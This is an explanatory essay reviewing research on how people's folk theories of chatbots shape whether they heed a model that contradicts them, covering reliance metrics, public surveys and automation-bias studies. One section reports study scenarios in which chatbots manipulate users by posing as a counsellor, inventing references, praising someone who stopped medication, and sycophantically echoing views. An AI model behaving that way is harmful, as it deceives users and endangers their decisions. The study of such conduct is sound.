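# How people's folk theories of AI minds affect whether they heed a model that disagrees with them

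## What it means to heed a model that disagrees

Large language models are AI systems that learn from enormous amounts of text to produce more of it, and a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT is a product that wraps one in a conversation. People usually come to a chatbot for an answer. Often enough, though, they already have one, and the chatbot's is different. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, built an experiment out of such moments. A participant reads a question about whether Colombia or Germany has the larger population and picks Colombia. The screen then shows Germany as ChatGPT's choice and offers the chance to switch. Germany is correct, by roughly 84 million people to 52 million, so this participant would do well to switch. On the next question the advice may be wrong, and nothing on the screen marks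 the difference. (Participants believed that ChatGPT was advising them. The researchers had in fact taken the advice from earlier participants' answers, which let them control how accurate it was.)

What the participant does next may depend on what they take ChatGPT to be. Someone who thinks of it as a lookup service will assume that it has the figures. Someone who thinks it only strings likely words together may see no reason to change their answer, while someone who thinks it worked the question out may wonder what they missed. Other people think of it as a being with feelings, and it is unclear how that belief should affect their confidence about the population of Colombia. The question is whether everyday theories like these change what people do when a model contradicts them, warns them or objects to a request, and whether the change leaves them right more often, since listening more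 helps only where what the model says is sound.

Heeding a model means changing or re-examining one's own answer because the model disagreed. Experiments mostly record whether the person adopted the model's answer. Someone who rechecks their answer after the model disagrees, finds it sound and keeps it has heeded the model, but in the data they look the same as someone who ignored it.

### Folk theories

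Anthropologists call an everyday account of this sort a folk theory. In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) calls it "folk" because a social group shares it and people learn it from daily life and conversation, whereas specialists learn theirs from scientific literature and experiments. Kempton calls it a "theory" because it uses abstractions that apply to many similar situations, lets people predict what will happen, and guides what they do, even if they can't state it.

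Kempton interviewed people in Michigan about their home thermostats and found two theories of how the dial works. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room's temperature and turns the furnace on and off to hold it at the setting. In the valve theory, the dial works like the knob on a gas burner, so turning it further produces more heat. Engineers side with the feedback theory. The furnace runs at a constant rate, so setting the dial to 85 doesn't bring a cold house to 68 degrees any sooner. Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties, told Kempton he was ignorant about thermostats, then explained a complete valve theory by comparing the dial to a car's gas pedal. He said that in a cold house he might turn the dial up high to get heat quickly and turn it down later, but that this felt sinful and one really ought to pick a comfortable setting and bear the cold. When he picks one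 setting and waits, he acts exactly as a believer in the feedback theory would, though he holds the valve theory.

Two of the twelve people in Kempton's detailed interviews gave the valve theory in full, and at least three more gave part of it. From these interviews and two small surveys from Wales and Massachusetts, Kempton estimated that a quarter to a half of Americans used at least some of the theory. Kempton also examined automatic recordings of thermostat settings from 26 townhouses in New Jersey. In one house, the setting changed around waking, midday and the evening. In another, somebody moved the dial at least hourly whenever anyone was likely to be awake, as one would expect of a person trying to balance the heat coming in against the heat leaking out. The match with the valve theory is suggestive, but nobody had interviewed the families in the recorded houses, so Kempton inferred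 their theories from the thermostat settings.

Later British work has only partly supported the scheme. *Case studies of mental models in home heat control* found people who held the feedback theory but had more trouble classifying the rest. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* used a year of records from 47 flats and found that about a quarter of households hardly touched their controls, so their behaviour reveals little about which theory they held.

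Kempton's paper found that a wrong theory of the thermostat often works in practice. The valve theory implies that a lower setting burns less fuel, which is true, although the real reason is that a warmer house loses more heat through its walls. One informant's husband held the more accurate feedback theory, but wrongly concluded from it that turning the heat down for a while wouldn't lower the heating bill, because the furnace would have to make up the difference afterwards. Similarly, a more accurate theory of a language model might lead people to act on its objections less well than a false one would. The only way to find out is to count people's right and wrong decisions.

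Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, applies the idea to language models and finds folk theories at two extremes, from slogans like "just autocomplete" to talk of nascent minds. Each starts from something true. Developers first train a model to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. But the finished product has had further training and may come with search, external memory and other tools, so the slogan describes only one stage of training, not the whole system. Lin also points out that "folk" describes the manner of explaining, not the speaker's sophistication; researchers hold folk theories too.

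Two of these theories bear most directly on disagreement. The pattern-matcher theory is the belief that a model only continues or recombines text, without understanding it. The reasoner theory is the belief that a model works through a problem and has grounds for its answer. Even if the pattern-matcher theory is true, it doesn't justify ignoring the model. A thermometer doesn't understand fever, but a person who feels fine and sees a reading of 39.5 degrees should still take it seriously, because thermometers are usually right. Lin makes a related distinction between task competence, which is what a system can reliably do, and agency, which is whether it has beliefs or goals of its own. Whether ordinary users make this distinction is an empirical question.

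### Crediting a machine with thought and with feeling

People also see "having a mind" as more than one thing. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) ran online surveys in which people compared 13 characters two at a time. The characters included an adult man and woman, an infant, a dog, a frog, a dead woman, God, and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey dealt with a single mental capacity or personal judgement, so one respondent might judge which character was more able to feel pain in each of 78 pairs. The researchers used 2,399 completed surveys to work out which of 18 mental capacities went together.

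The mental capacities fell into two clusters, Experience and Agency. Experience included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and consciousness, while Agency included self-control, memory, planning, communication and thought. Respondents rated God high in Agency and low in Experience. Experience accounted for 88 per cent of the variation and Agency for only 8, so a single scale from less mind to more would have captured much of the pattern, and 13 characters are not many to build a theory on. Still, the two dimensions were linked to different moral judgments. Respondents thought that characters high in Agency more deserved punishment if they caused a death, and said it would be more painful to harm characters high in Experience.

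Colombatto and colleagues apply the distinction to ChatGPT and call the two sides intelligence and experience. Intelligence attribution is how far a person credits a system with knowing, remembering, planning and reasoning. Experience attribution is how far they credit it with feelings, sensations and emotions. The word anthropomorphism, which means treating or describing a non-human thing as if it had human traits, covers both. A name, a face or a warm voice may raise both at once, so an experimenter who finds that people trust the friendlier machine more can't tell which attribution caused the extra trust. Only intelligence seems relevant to a question about populations, such as whether Germany has more people than Colombia, because answering it takes knowledge rather than feelings.

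### Counting who moves, and when

Nearly all the experiments use a procedure that psychologists first developed to study human advisers. The person answers, sees the advice, and answers again. Researchers need the first answer to tell whether the advice changed anything. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which used this procedure.

Where the answer is a choice, the simplest measure is the switch rate, the share of disagreements in which a person abandons their first answer for the model's. In the population experiment it was 58 per cent. Where the answer is a number, people can move part of the way, and researchers use the weight of advice:

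weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone estimates the distance between two cities at 400 kilometres, learns that an adviser estimated 600, and settles on 460. They moved 60 of the 200 kilometres towards the advice, so they gave it a weight of 0.3. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and a weight of 1 means adopting it outright. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 people and found that what the experimenters told people about the adviser was the only factor that independently predicted the weight. People moved 32 per cent of the way when the description suggested poor advice, 37 per cent when it was neutral and 48 per cent when it suggested good advice.

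The average weight a person gives to advice can hide how they use it. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) explain in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* that a mean weight of 0.3 could come from someone who always moves three tenths of the way towards the advice, or from someone who ignores it seven times in ten and adopts it fully the other three. Earlier research had found this mix of ignoring and adopting advice when the advisers were human. In the 2024 study, 89 people estimated the proportions of two colours with a machine's help, and simple averaging of their own estimate and the machine's described most participants best.

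Neither measure shows whether people changed their minds when they should have. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) applies both measures to language models and treats this question as the harder problem. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) offer the usual solution in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. They set aside every case in which the person and the model initially agree, then sort the rest.

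| Person's first answer | Model's answer | Person's final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | the model's | correct AI reliance |
| wrong | right | their own | under-reliance |
| right | wrong | their own | correct self-reliance |
| right | wrong | the model's | over-reliance |

Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the model's answer when they were wrong at first and the model is right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their answer when they were right at first and the model is wrong. Under-reliance means rejecting the model when it is right and you are wrong. Over-reliance means following the model when it is wrong, but researchers count it in different ways. Ten of the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review use an older scheme that also counts cases where the person was wrong from the start and the model repeated the error. Schemmer and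 colleagues exclude those cases because the model didn't change the person's answer.

Discrimination is the switch rate when the model is right minus the switch rate when it is wrong. It is zero for anyone who switches equally often in both cases. With two options, it equals relative AI reliance plus relative self-reliance minus one.

Schemmer and colleagues' data show why discrimination needs calculating. They had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a classifier, and chose the reviews so that half of the advice was wrong. Among participants who saw only the verdict, relative AI reliance was 29.6 per cent and relative self-reliance 71.9 per cent. The researchers took the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice fairly well. That reading is hard to sustain, because these participants gave in to wrong advice 28.1 per cent of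 the time, almost as often as they gave in to right advice (29.6 per cent). Discrimination was about 1.5 percentage points, so they mostly kept their own answers whether the advice was right or wrong.

For other participants, who also saw which words had driven the classifier's verdict, the same sum gives about 8.3 points. The researchers tested the two rates separately, and the rise in relative AI reliance only just reached the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.05). People can also follow an AI more often without any such improvement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by two to four points, but their effect on how often people followed the AI did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice.

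### When switching pays

Whether a person should want to switch more often depends on how good the model is compared with them, and in a task with two options the relation is exact. Let the model be right with frequency *a* and the person with frequency *h*, and let them disagree on a share *d* of the questions. With two options, exactly one of them is right in every disagreement. Write *x* for the share of all questions on which only the model is right, and *y* for the share on which only the person is. Then *d* = *x* + *y*. Questions that both get right add equally to *a* and *h*, so *a* − *h* = *x* − *y*. Adding the two equations gives *x* = (*d* + *a* − *h*)/2, and dividing by *d* gives the share of disagreements in which the model is right:

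*x*/*d* = 1/2 + (*a* − *h*)/(2*d*)

If a person is right 70 per cent of the time, a model is right 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 34 of every 100 questions. The model is right on 27 of those and the person on 7. The formula gives the model's share as 0.5 + 0.20/0.68, or about 0.79.

If a person and a more accurate model tend to make the same mistakes, they will disagree less often, and each disagreement will be stronger evidence that the model is right. For example, if the model answers 20 more questions correctly than the person and they disagree on only 20, the model is right in all 20. In tasks with more than two options, they can also disagree when both are wrong. This lowers the share of disagreements in which the model is right by half the proportion of disagreements in which both are wrong.

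Suppose a folk theory makes people switch more often, and equally so whether the model is right or wrong. If they switch in a fraction *s* of disagreements, they gain *sx* and lose *sy*, so their accuracy changes by *s*(*a* − *h*). In our example, a person who switches at random in half of the 34 disagreements gains 13.5 correct answers on average and loses 3.5, which raises their accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent. If the person were instead right 90 per cent of the time and the model 70, switching at the same rate would lower the person's accuracy from 90 to 80 per cent. Such a theory therefore helps if *a* exceeds *h*, harms if *h* exceeds *a*, and makes no difference if they are equal.

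Discrimination helps in all three situations. The person who scores 70 alone and makes 17 switches, all of them among the 27 cases in which the model is right, reaches 87 instead of 80. If *D* stands for discrimination and *s* for the overall switch rate, the full expression is

change in accuracy = *s*(*a* − *h*) + (2*xy*/*d*)*D*

and the factor in front of *D* is never negative. How much it matters varies a good deal. In the example with the better model, ten extra points of discrimination add about 1.1 points of accuracy, while ten extra points of switching add 2. Someone who always defers shows no discrimination whatever and still scores 90. So with a model far better than its user, a crude theory that makes people defer can do more for them than a subtle one that makes them choosy. Perfect discrimination would take them to 97, but people who were good at spotting which answers to change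 would not have needed so much help in the first place.

In the population experiment, the advice was right 62.5 per cent of the time and participants' first answers 62.7 per cent of the time, and the two conflicted on 38.6 per cent of trials. With those figures, the formula gives the advice about a 50 per cent chance of being right in each disagreement. Participants switched in more than half of the disagreements, and their accuracy went from 62.7 to 63.1 per cent. A belief about ChatGPT that only made them more willing to switch could not have noticeably improved their accuracy in this experiment.

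Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, analyse the parallel case in which people see the model's recommendation before forming a view, as happens in much real work. When people can't tell good recommendations from bad, their accuracy rises linearly with how often they comply, provided the model beats chance, but never exceeds the model's own. The paper also shows that opposite behaviour can produce the same accuracy. With a model that is right 70 per cent of the time, people end up 60 per cent accurate if they accept 30 per cent of its recommendations, all of them correct, or if they accept 90 per cent and reject only correct ones.

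### Measured, manipulated and inferred theories

Studies differ in how they assess people's folk theories. Colombatto and colleagues measured them by asking participants to rate what ChatGPT was capable of, and compared the ratings with how often each person took its advice. This comparison can reveal a correlation, but good results from ChatGPT may lead a person both to think it clever and to get used to following it, without either causing the other. Asking people how much they trust a system doesn't replace asking what they think it is or observing what they do. Raees and Papangelis found that trust ratings don't necessarily show whether people rely on a system appropriately.

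To learn whether a folk theory affects behavior, researchers have to manipulate it. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 48 people to watch one of two videos before writing a cover letter with an AI writing assistant. One video explained how to use the assistant, and the other also explained how it works. The researchers had planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some of the suggestions. People who saw the fuller explanation understood the system better but handed in letters with more errors. This fits the example of the husband and his heating bill fairly well, but the sample was small, and in a pilot with eight people, those who saw the fuller explanation had accepted fewer flawed suggestions. A video can also change more than people's theories, since it may make them more comfortable with the tool, or more inclined to use it because someone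 took the trouble to explain it.

Much of the evidence from outside the laboratory is even weaker, because nobody asked the people involved what they believed. Researchers have to infer their theories from their behaviour, as in Kempton's thermostat study, and behaviour usually has several possible explanations. Kempton acknowledged this about the family that kept changing its thermostat setting. They may have held the valve theory, or they may have disagreed about how warm they wanted to be.

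## What people think a chatbot is doing when it answers

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what a chatbot does when someone asks it a question. Forty-five per cent said it looks up the exact answer in a database. Another 28 per cent said it guesses which words should come next from learned patterns, 21 per cent said it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6 per cent said a human in the background writes each answer. The margin of error is 3.2 points. These figures come from *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a post on Punya Mishra's website that analyses the pollsters' published data.

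Using chatbots seems to teach people little about this. Among regular users, 44 per cent chose the database and 27 per cent chose guessing words. About half of all respondents knew that chatbots can make things up, and non-users did slightly better than users (52 per cent to 49). Many respondents must have got their ideas from somewhere other than experience. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults, 51 per cent said they didn't use chatbots, though 87 per cent had heard of them.

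None of the four options in the Searchlight question describes a system that works a problem out, so anyone who holds the reasoner theory had to choose something else. The 28 per cent do not all hold the pattern-matcher theory either, since a person can know that a model predicts words and still think it has grounds for what it produces. The database answer is less wrong than it sounds, because many chatbots now search the web before they reply. The post suggests that people who picture a lookup will trust the answers too much. That is plausible, but it is a guess, because the poll asked about beliefs and did not measure behaviour.

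### Tools, brains and librarians

People give a wider range of theories when they can use their own words. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked about a thousand Americans a month, in 12 of the months between May 2023 and August 2024, to complete the sentence "AI is like...". They sorted the 11,790 usable answers into 20 dominant metaphors, first with clustering software and then by hand. Tools and brains each made up 10 per cent of the answers, search engines 9, assistants and robots 8 each, libraries 5, friends 2, gods 1 and thieves 0.5.

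These categories overlap more than one would guess from the percentages. One participant in the search-engine group wrote that AI was like "if google pretended to be a human". Another, in the library group, described a librarian who can recite information about every book on the shelves. So someone may talk about a chatbot as if it were a person and still believe that it retrieves its answers.

To score human-likeness, the researchers used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit a metaphor better than "it". "He is a teacher" is a more likely sentence than "It is a teacher", so a teacher counts as human-like. The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34 per cent over the period. Teachers, friends and assistants became more common, while computers and search engines became less common. Warmth rose by 41 per cent and competence fell by 8 per cent, but the scoring of both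 was crude. The software compared each metaphor with lists of warm, cold, competent and incompetent words, and it rated "It grinds my gears" as warm, for example.

People's metaphors for AI and their implicit perceptions of its human-likeness, warmth and competence predicted their trust in it, though apparently less strongly than Cheng and colleagues say. Demographics, the date and how often people used AI explained 12 per cent of the variation in trust. The 20 metaphors added 3 percentage points, and the scores for implicit perceptions added another 6. People who compared AI to a brain or a god trusted it more, and people who compared it to a thief trusted it less. Human-likeness was a weaker predictor than warmth or competence. Cheng and colleagues measured people's theories but didn't manipulate them, and they caution that their data can't show whether metaphors affect behaviour.

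Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, ran focus groups and found that people build their folk theories of chatbots by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from their own chats, and comparing chatbots to familiar objects, much as Kempton's informant Bill compared a thermostat to a gas pedal. These theories then shape how people use the chatbot.

*Where Information Comes From*, a study by the American news and technology research centre CNTI, draws on interviews with people in the United States and India who used chatbots at least weekly. The interviewees shared their screens while using chatbots. Many talked about what a chatbot "thinks" or "understands", and one called chatbots "nothing but a library". Most assumed that a chatbot had read the pages it linked to and reported them accurately, so they seldom opened the links. They did check answers when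 the stakes were high or when an answer clashed with what they already believed. When they checked because of a clash, they were heeding the chatbot in the broad sense, since the disagreement made them look again. But this habit also means that an answer that agrees with someone's mistake tends to go unchecked.

CNTI corrects its interviewees by explaining that chatbots answer from patterns and algorithms, not reasoning. This explanation is itself the pattern-matcher theory, which supports Lin's remark that researchers hold folk theories too.

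### Feelings and motives

Many people also will not rule out that a model has experiences. Colombatto and Fleming found in 2024 that most of their US participants thought there was at least some possibility that language models have phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it feels like to be one. *AI and Consciousness* (2026), which reviews this research, also reports a representative survey in which about 20 per cent of US adults judged that sentient AI already exists. The two findings are compatible because people can consider something possible without believing it is true. People still attribute far less sentience to AI than to living things.

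*Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* notes that people who knew AI systems better attributed more consciousness to them. The same paper describes research in which a system seemed more conscious when it used phrases like "I might be wrong", an emotional tone, or personal recollections. In the survey that *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes, self-reflection and expressed emotion affected the impression of consciousness more than apparent knowledge did, though the same cue strengthened the impression for some respondents and weakened it for others. A model that disagrees politely, with a hedge and some sympathy, might therefore lead people to attribute more conscious experience to it without giving them any better reason to believe what it says.

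Perceptions of sentience also vary by product. *Digital Companionship* (2025) compared users of ChatGPT with users of Replika, a companion chatbot app. Replika users rated their chatbot about 1.1 standard deviations higher on sentience, but their trust in AI generally was only about a third of a standard deviation higher. Because people choose which app to use, the comparison can't separate the effect of the app from the kind of person who wants it. Still, a large difference in perceived sentience evidently needn't come with an equally large difference in trust.

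The best-known believer is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who said publicly in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was conscious. LaMDA had produced statements about being happy or sad at times. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* recounts that Lemoine even sought legal representation for LaMDA's interests. His view of what people owed the model had changed, but the episode doesn't show whether he would have deferred to it about a matter of fact.

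People who suspect a motive behind a chatbot's reply may attribute it to someone other than the model. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed eleven scenarios to 34 people aged 18 to 29. Each scenario had a manipulative reply and a neutral one, and the researchers asked those who noticed the manipulation whom they held responsible. When a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 named the company, 8 the model and 2 the user. When a chatbot listed academic references that looked invented, 13 named the model and 11 the company. Six people blamed the user for falling for excessive flattery.

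Participants' explanations reflected different folk theories. One participant thought the company had made the model manipulate people on purpose. Another attributed manipulation to a language model's nature to respond to input, which implies that nobody had a motive. A third took a potentially biased suggestion as "objective fact" and didn't think it could be deceptive.

One scenario in the study comes close to a chatbot disagreeing with its user. The user says they have stopped taking their medication and feel they are waking up to their true self. The manipulative reply praises their courage, while the neutral one warns that stopping can be risky and recommends seeing a professional. One participant found the praise heart-warming, then read the warning and thought, "what if what I'm doing is wrong?" Reading the warning was enough to make them reconsider, without anyone first teaching them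 a better theory of chatbots, though they were only imagining being the user.

### What a contradiction would mean under each theory

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to polish a letter saying that the landlord must return a deposit within 14 days, and the chatbot replies that the limit is 30 days. How the tenant interprets this reply should depend on what they think produced it. The table lists predictions drawn from the content of each theory, but people don't always act on what they believe. Bill, for example, held the valve theory and still felt he ought to leave the dial alone.

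| What the person takes the chatbot to be | What its disagreement amounts to | Predicted response |
|---|---|---|
| A lookup service | It has found a record that conflicts with their answer | Defer on facts, unless the record may be old or about something else; shrug off objections to a plan |
| A prewritten script | Somebody wrote the reply in advance, without knowing their case | Treat a warning as boilerplate |
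| A pattern matcher | It has produced a sentence that is likely in this context | Keep their own answer |
| A reasoner | It has a ground that one could examine | Ask for the ground and recheck their own |
| A being with feelings | It may have a motive, such as concern or resentment | Defer or resist, depending on the motive they see |
| A company's instrument | The company may want them to believe it | Discount the reply where the company stands to gain |

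A tenant with the lookup theory will probably correct the letter, perhaps after asking whether the chatbot has the right country. If the chatbot then objects that the letter's tone will antagonise the landlord, the same tenant has little reason to listen, because no database holds the answer to that. A tenant with the reasoner theory has reason to consider both objections. People who hold the two theories should therefore respond similarly in experiments with trivia questions and differently when the disagreement is about judgement.

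The prediction for the pattern-matcher theory holds only for people who conclude that, because a chatbot only predicts words, its answer is no evidence. The Searchlight poll doesn't show how many of the 28 per cent draw that conclusion. Others may notice that when many people have written correctly about a subject, a likely sentence about it is often true. They would take the 30 days seriously but be warier of an answer about an obscure local rule.

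The theory doesn't clearly predict whether attributing experience to a chatbot makes people more or less likely to heed it. People who think it is concerned for the tenant have a reason to listen, while those who think it wants to please or to get its own way have a reason not to.

One participant in Shi and colleagues' interviews expressed the company theory by saying that an over-agreeable chatbot was "echoing your view so you stay engaged". Agreeing with the user whatever the evidence is called sycophancy. Someone who expects it might give extra weight to a chatbot that contradicts them, but that is justified only if the chatbot gives way more readily when it is wrong. The better model in the earlier example was right in 27 of 34 disagreements, or about 79 per cent. If it gave way in a random half of them, it would on average still be right in 79 per cent of the rest. If it gave way more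 readily when it was right, its remaining disagreements would be worse evidence.

### What "just autocomplete" gets right

Whether people would do well to act on these theories depends partly on how far the theories are true. Lin sorts the common errors into six:

1. Models are just autocomplete, or "stochastic parrots".
2. They produce the average of the internet.
3. They only memorise their training data.
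4. They remember everything about the user, or nothing.
5. Their safety training is a removable filter over a neutral core.
6. They think like humans, or they understand nothing.

Several of these beliefs would affect how a person interprets a disagreement with the model. A person who believes the second may take a contradiction as a report of what most people online think. The third is close to the lookup theory. The fifth matters most for warnings, because a person who believes it can attribute a warning to the filter and imagine that the "real" model underneath would have agreed with them. Lin replies that developers' later training changes the model's weights, the same numbers that encode its knowledge and skills, so there is no untouched model underneath. The mistake is easy to make because some products do add separate filters on top.

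"Just autocomplete" accurately describes how a language model produces text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token based on the tokens so far, and a sampling procedure picks one. But people are mistaken when they use the phrase to set a limit on what the whole system can do. Lin gives the example of GeneGPT, which connects a language model to public genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. GeneGPT still works by predicting tokens, but some of those tokens are database queries, and the results are added to the text from which it predicts the next ones.

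Mathematics is a harder test for the slogan, since new results can't be copied. Lin cites AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model proposes solutions and a separate program scores them. On 67 problems, it matched the best known answer for most and improved on it for several. By late 2026, AI models had proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to settle for decades, and proof-checking software had verified some of the proofs line by line.

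A proof matters here because its grounds are written out, so anyone able to follow the steps can check them. Whether the steps hold doesn't depend on what produced them. So even if a chatbot does predict the next word, it can still have grounds worth examining. The proofs don't settle whether a model understands mathematics as a person does, and Lin denies that models have human-like understanding or consciousness. The proofs also don't show that a chatbot is right about a tenant's deposit. To judge that, the tenant needs to know how often that chatbot is right about similar questions.

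The theories people reported in the surveys may also be out of date. Cheng and colleagues stopped collecting metaphors in August 2024, when there was still reasonable support for one participant's description of AI as an uncle who is right half the time.

### Do people who know less trust more?

Teaching people how chatbots work might reduce any excess trust caused by false theories, and some evidence supports this. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh. Those who said they understood how language models work gave ChatGPT an average trust rating of 3.06 out of 5, compared with 3.35 for those who said they didn't or weren't sure. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.049), and the students were rating their own understanding. The gap between frequent users (3.43) and infrequent users (2.85) was larger.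 Perceived expertise was among the strongest predictors of trust, while human-likeness was not a significant one.

*GenAI-101*, a survey of 568 undergraduates, also measured how accurately students judged what chatbots can do. They often overestimated it, but those who knew more about how generative AI works were more accurate. Accuracy is better evidence than a trust rating, because lower trust is an improvement only in someone who trusted too much before.

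*Mechanism Awareness and Unverified Reliance on Generative AI for Health Information* (Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz, 2026) reports a survey of 3,348 adults in Poland, 2,590 of whom had used chatbots for health questions. The survey scored each person from 0 to 3 on statements about how chatbots produce answers and asked whether they had followed a chatbot's health advice without checking it. Before adjustment, knowledge was barely related to following advice unchecked: each extra point multiplied the odds by 0.98, which is indistinguishable from 1. After adjustment for seven other characteristics, including how often people used chatbots, the figure fell to 0.61, so each extra point was associated with 39% lower odds.

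This pattern would appear if people who know more about chatbots also use them more, and heavy users check answers less. The two tendencies then cancel out. Among people who use chatbots equally often, the better informed are more careful, but in the population as a whole they are not. Which figure matters for education depends on whether a course changes how often people use chatbots. If a course leads people to use them more, the adjusted figure will overstate its benefit. The adjusted figure also shrank to 0.81 when the researchers accounted for how often people used chatbots for health in particular.

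Shi and colleagues found no clear link between participants' self-rated AI literacy and how often they spotted manipulation, but a study of 34 people could easily have missed such a link.

Following advice without checking it does no harm when the advice is right, and a person who learns to distrust chatbots may start rejecting good advice along with bad. Wójcik and colleagues didn't record whether the advice was correct, or whether it contradicted what people already believed, so we can't tell from their figures whether people followed bad advice less often or rejected good advice more often.

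## Alarms that warn and robots that object

People worked with machines that contradicted them long before chatbots. For example, a warning light may come on when a pilot thinks the engine is fine, or an on-screen alert may warn a doctor that a drug they are prescribing could react with another. Researchers who study these alarms can often tell whether the machine was right, which Wójcik and colleagues couldn't do for chatbots' health advice. A smaller body of research covers robots that protest when someone gives them an order.

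### Acting on an alarm and trusting its silence

Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), uses the example of a cockpit warning for ice in the carburettor, which can make an engine fail. Meyer distinguishes two responses to such a system. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds. Reliance means not taking precautions while it is silent. (This is a narrower sense than in "over-reliance".)

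Compliance and reliance should depend on different facts. A pilot deciding whether to comply with the light needs to know how often there is ice when it is on, while one deciding whether to rely on it needs to know how often the carburettor is clear when it is off. Both figures depend on how common ice is and how well the device detects it.

Suppose ice forms on 20 of every 10,000 flights. The light comes on in 95 per cent of those flights, and also in 5 per cent of the 9,980 flights without ice. That makes 19 correct alarms and 499 false ones. So although the light detects nearly all the ice, it is correct only 3.7 per cent of the time when it comes on (19 of 518 flights). It is far more reliable when it stays off, since 9,481 of those 9,482 flights have no ice.

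A pilot who assumes that every alarm is false will be right 96 per cent of the time. Whether it is reasonable to ignore the light depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Acting on every alarm means about 26 needless responses for each useful one, so it is worthwhile only if a useful response prevents more than 26 times the harm a needless one causes. Warming the carburettor is easy and an engine failure can kill, so the pilot should probably do so whenever the light comes on. Landing at the nearest airport every time would be harder to justify. The chance of ice also rises from 0.2 to 3.7 per cent when the light comes on, which is a good reason to check the other instruments. A pilot who checks them, finds nothing and flies on has still heeded the alarm, even without concluding that there is ice.

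People respond less to an alarm after many false ones, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Some of this is learning, because a pilot who has seen hundreds of false alarms has good reason to expect another. The effect does harm when people discount the alarm more than its record justifies, or stop trusting the part of the system that works.

*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) reports an experiment in which 60 students in Israel looked for the digit 3 in blurred pictures, a task meant to resemble luggage screening. In half of the blocks, a cue came before each picture, red for a threat and green for none. In two groups, the green cues were right 90 per cent of the time, but the red cues were right 95 per cent of the time for one group and 75 per cent for the other. The group with the less accurate red cues showed no reliance on the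 green ones. Making the green cues less accurate did not measurably change how students responded to the red ones.

In every group, students did worse than they would have by obeying the cue and ignoring the picture. They saw after each answer whether it was correct, but still gave that feedback too little weight. Wiczorek and colleagues recorded what the students did and how confident they were, but not what they thought the cueing system was or how they thought it worked.

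### When people stop checking

Other studies have found people following machines too much. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues gave this research its main concept, automation bias, the tendency to let an automated aid's output replace one's own checking. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not announce it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it or despite evidence against it. In Meyer's terms, omission errors are failures of reliance and commission errors are failures of compliance.

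*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on work with Mosier, describes an experiment with 80 students in a basic flight simulator. They used a joystick to track a moving target and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers told participants that the aid could make both kinds of mistake, but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

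Participants with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average, compared with 0.18 for participants without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six, although the correct information was on the same screen.

Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) treated the results as a reason to worry about modern cockpit design. But participants with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, against 83.7 for those without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and lost about 6 on the 12 where it failed. Someone who obeyed the aid and never looked at a gauge would have scored 88, so the participants' own checking added almost nothing. Since the gauges were always right, participants could have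 used them to avoid most of the aid's mistakes while still benefiting from its help on the other events.

Skitka measured some of their beliefs after the flights. On average, participants thought the aid was about 82 per cent accurate, when it was actually 94 per cent, so they followed its mistakes despite underrating it. The more often participants thought the aid gave wrong instructions, the fewer commission errors they tended to make (a correlation of −0.44). (The report's text describes the opposite relationship, but the correlations are negative.) Those who thought the aid made them more accurate tended to make more commission errors (0.59). These errors correlated most strongly (0.66) with saying that the aid let them offload responsibility. These are beliefs about how good the aid was and whose job it was to watch the gauges. They are little evidence of what participants thought went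 on inside it, and participants who had relied on the aid may have formed them afterwards.

To test whether people trust computers more than gauges, Skitka asked 70 students to imagine that a flight computer indicated a fire in one engine and the gauges indicated a fire in the other. The students made 18 choices with different stated reliabilities. Some leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges, but on average they had no preference and mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had made commission errors because they didn't look at the gauges, not because they looked and trusted the computer more.

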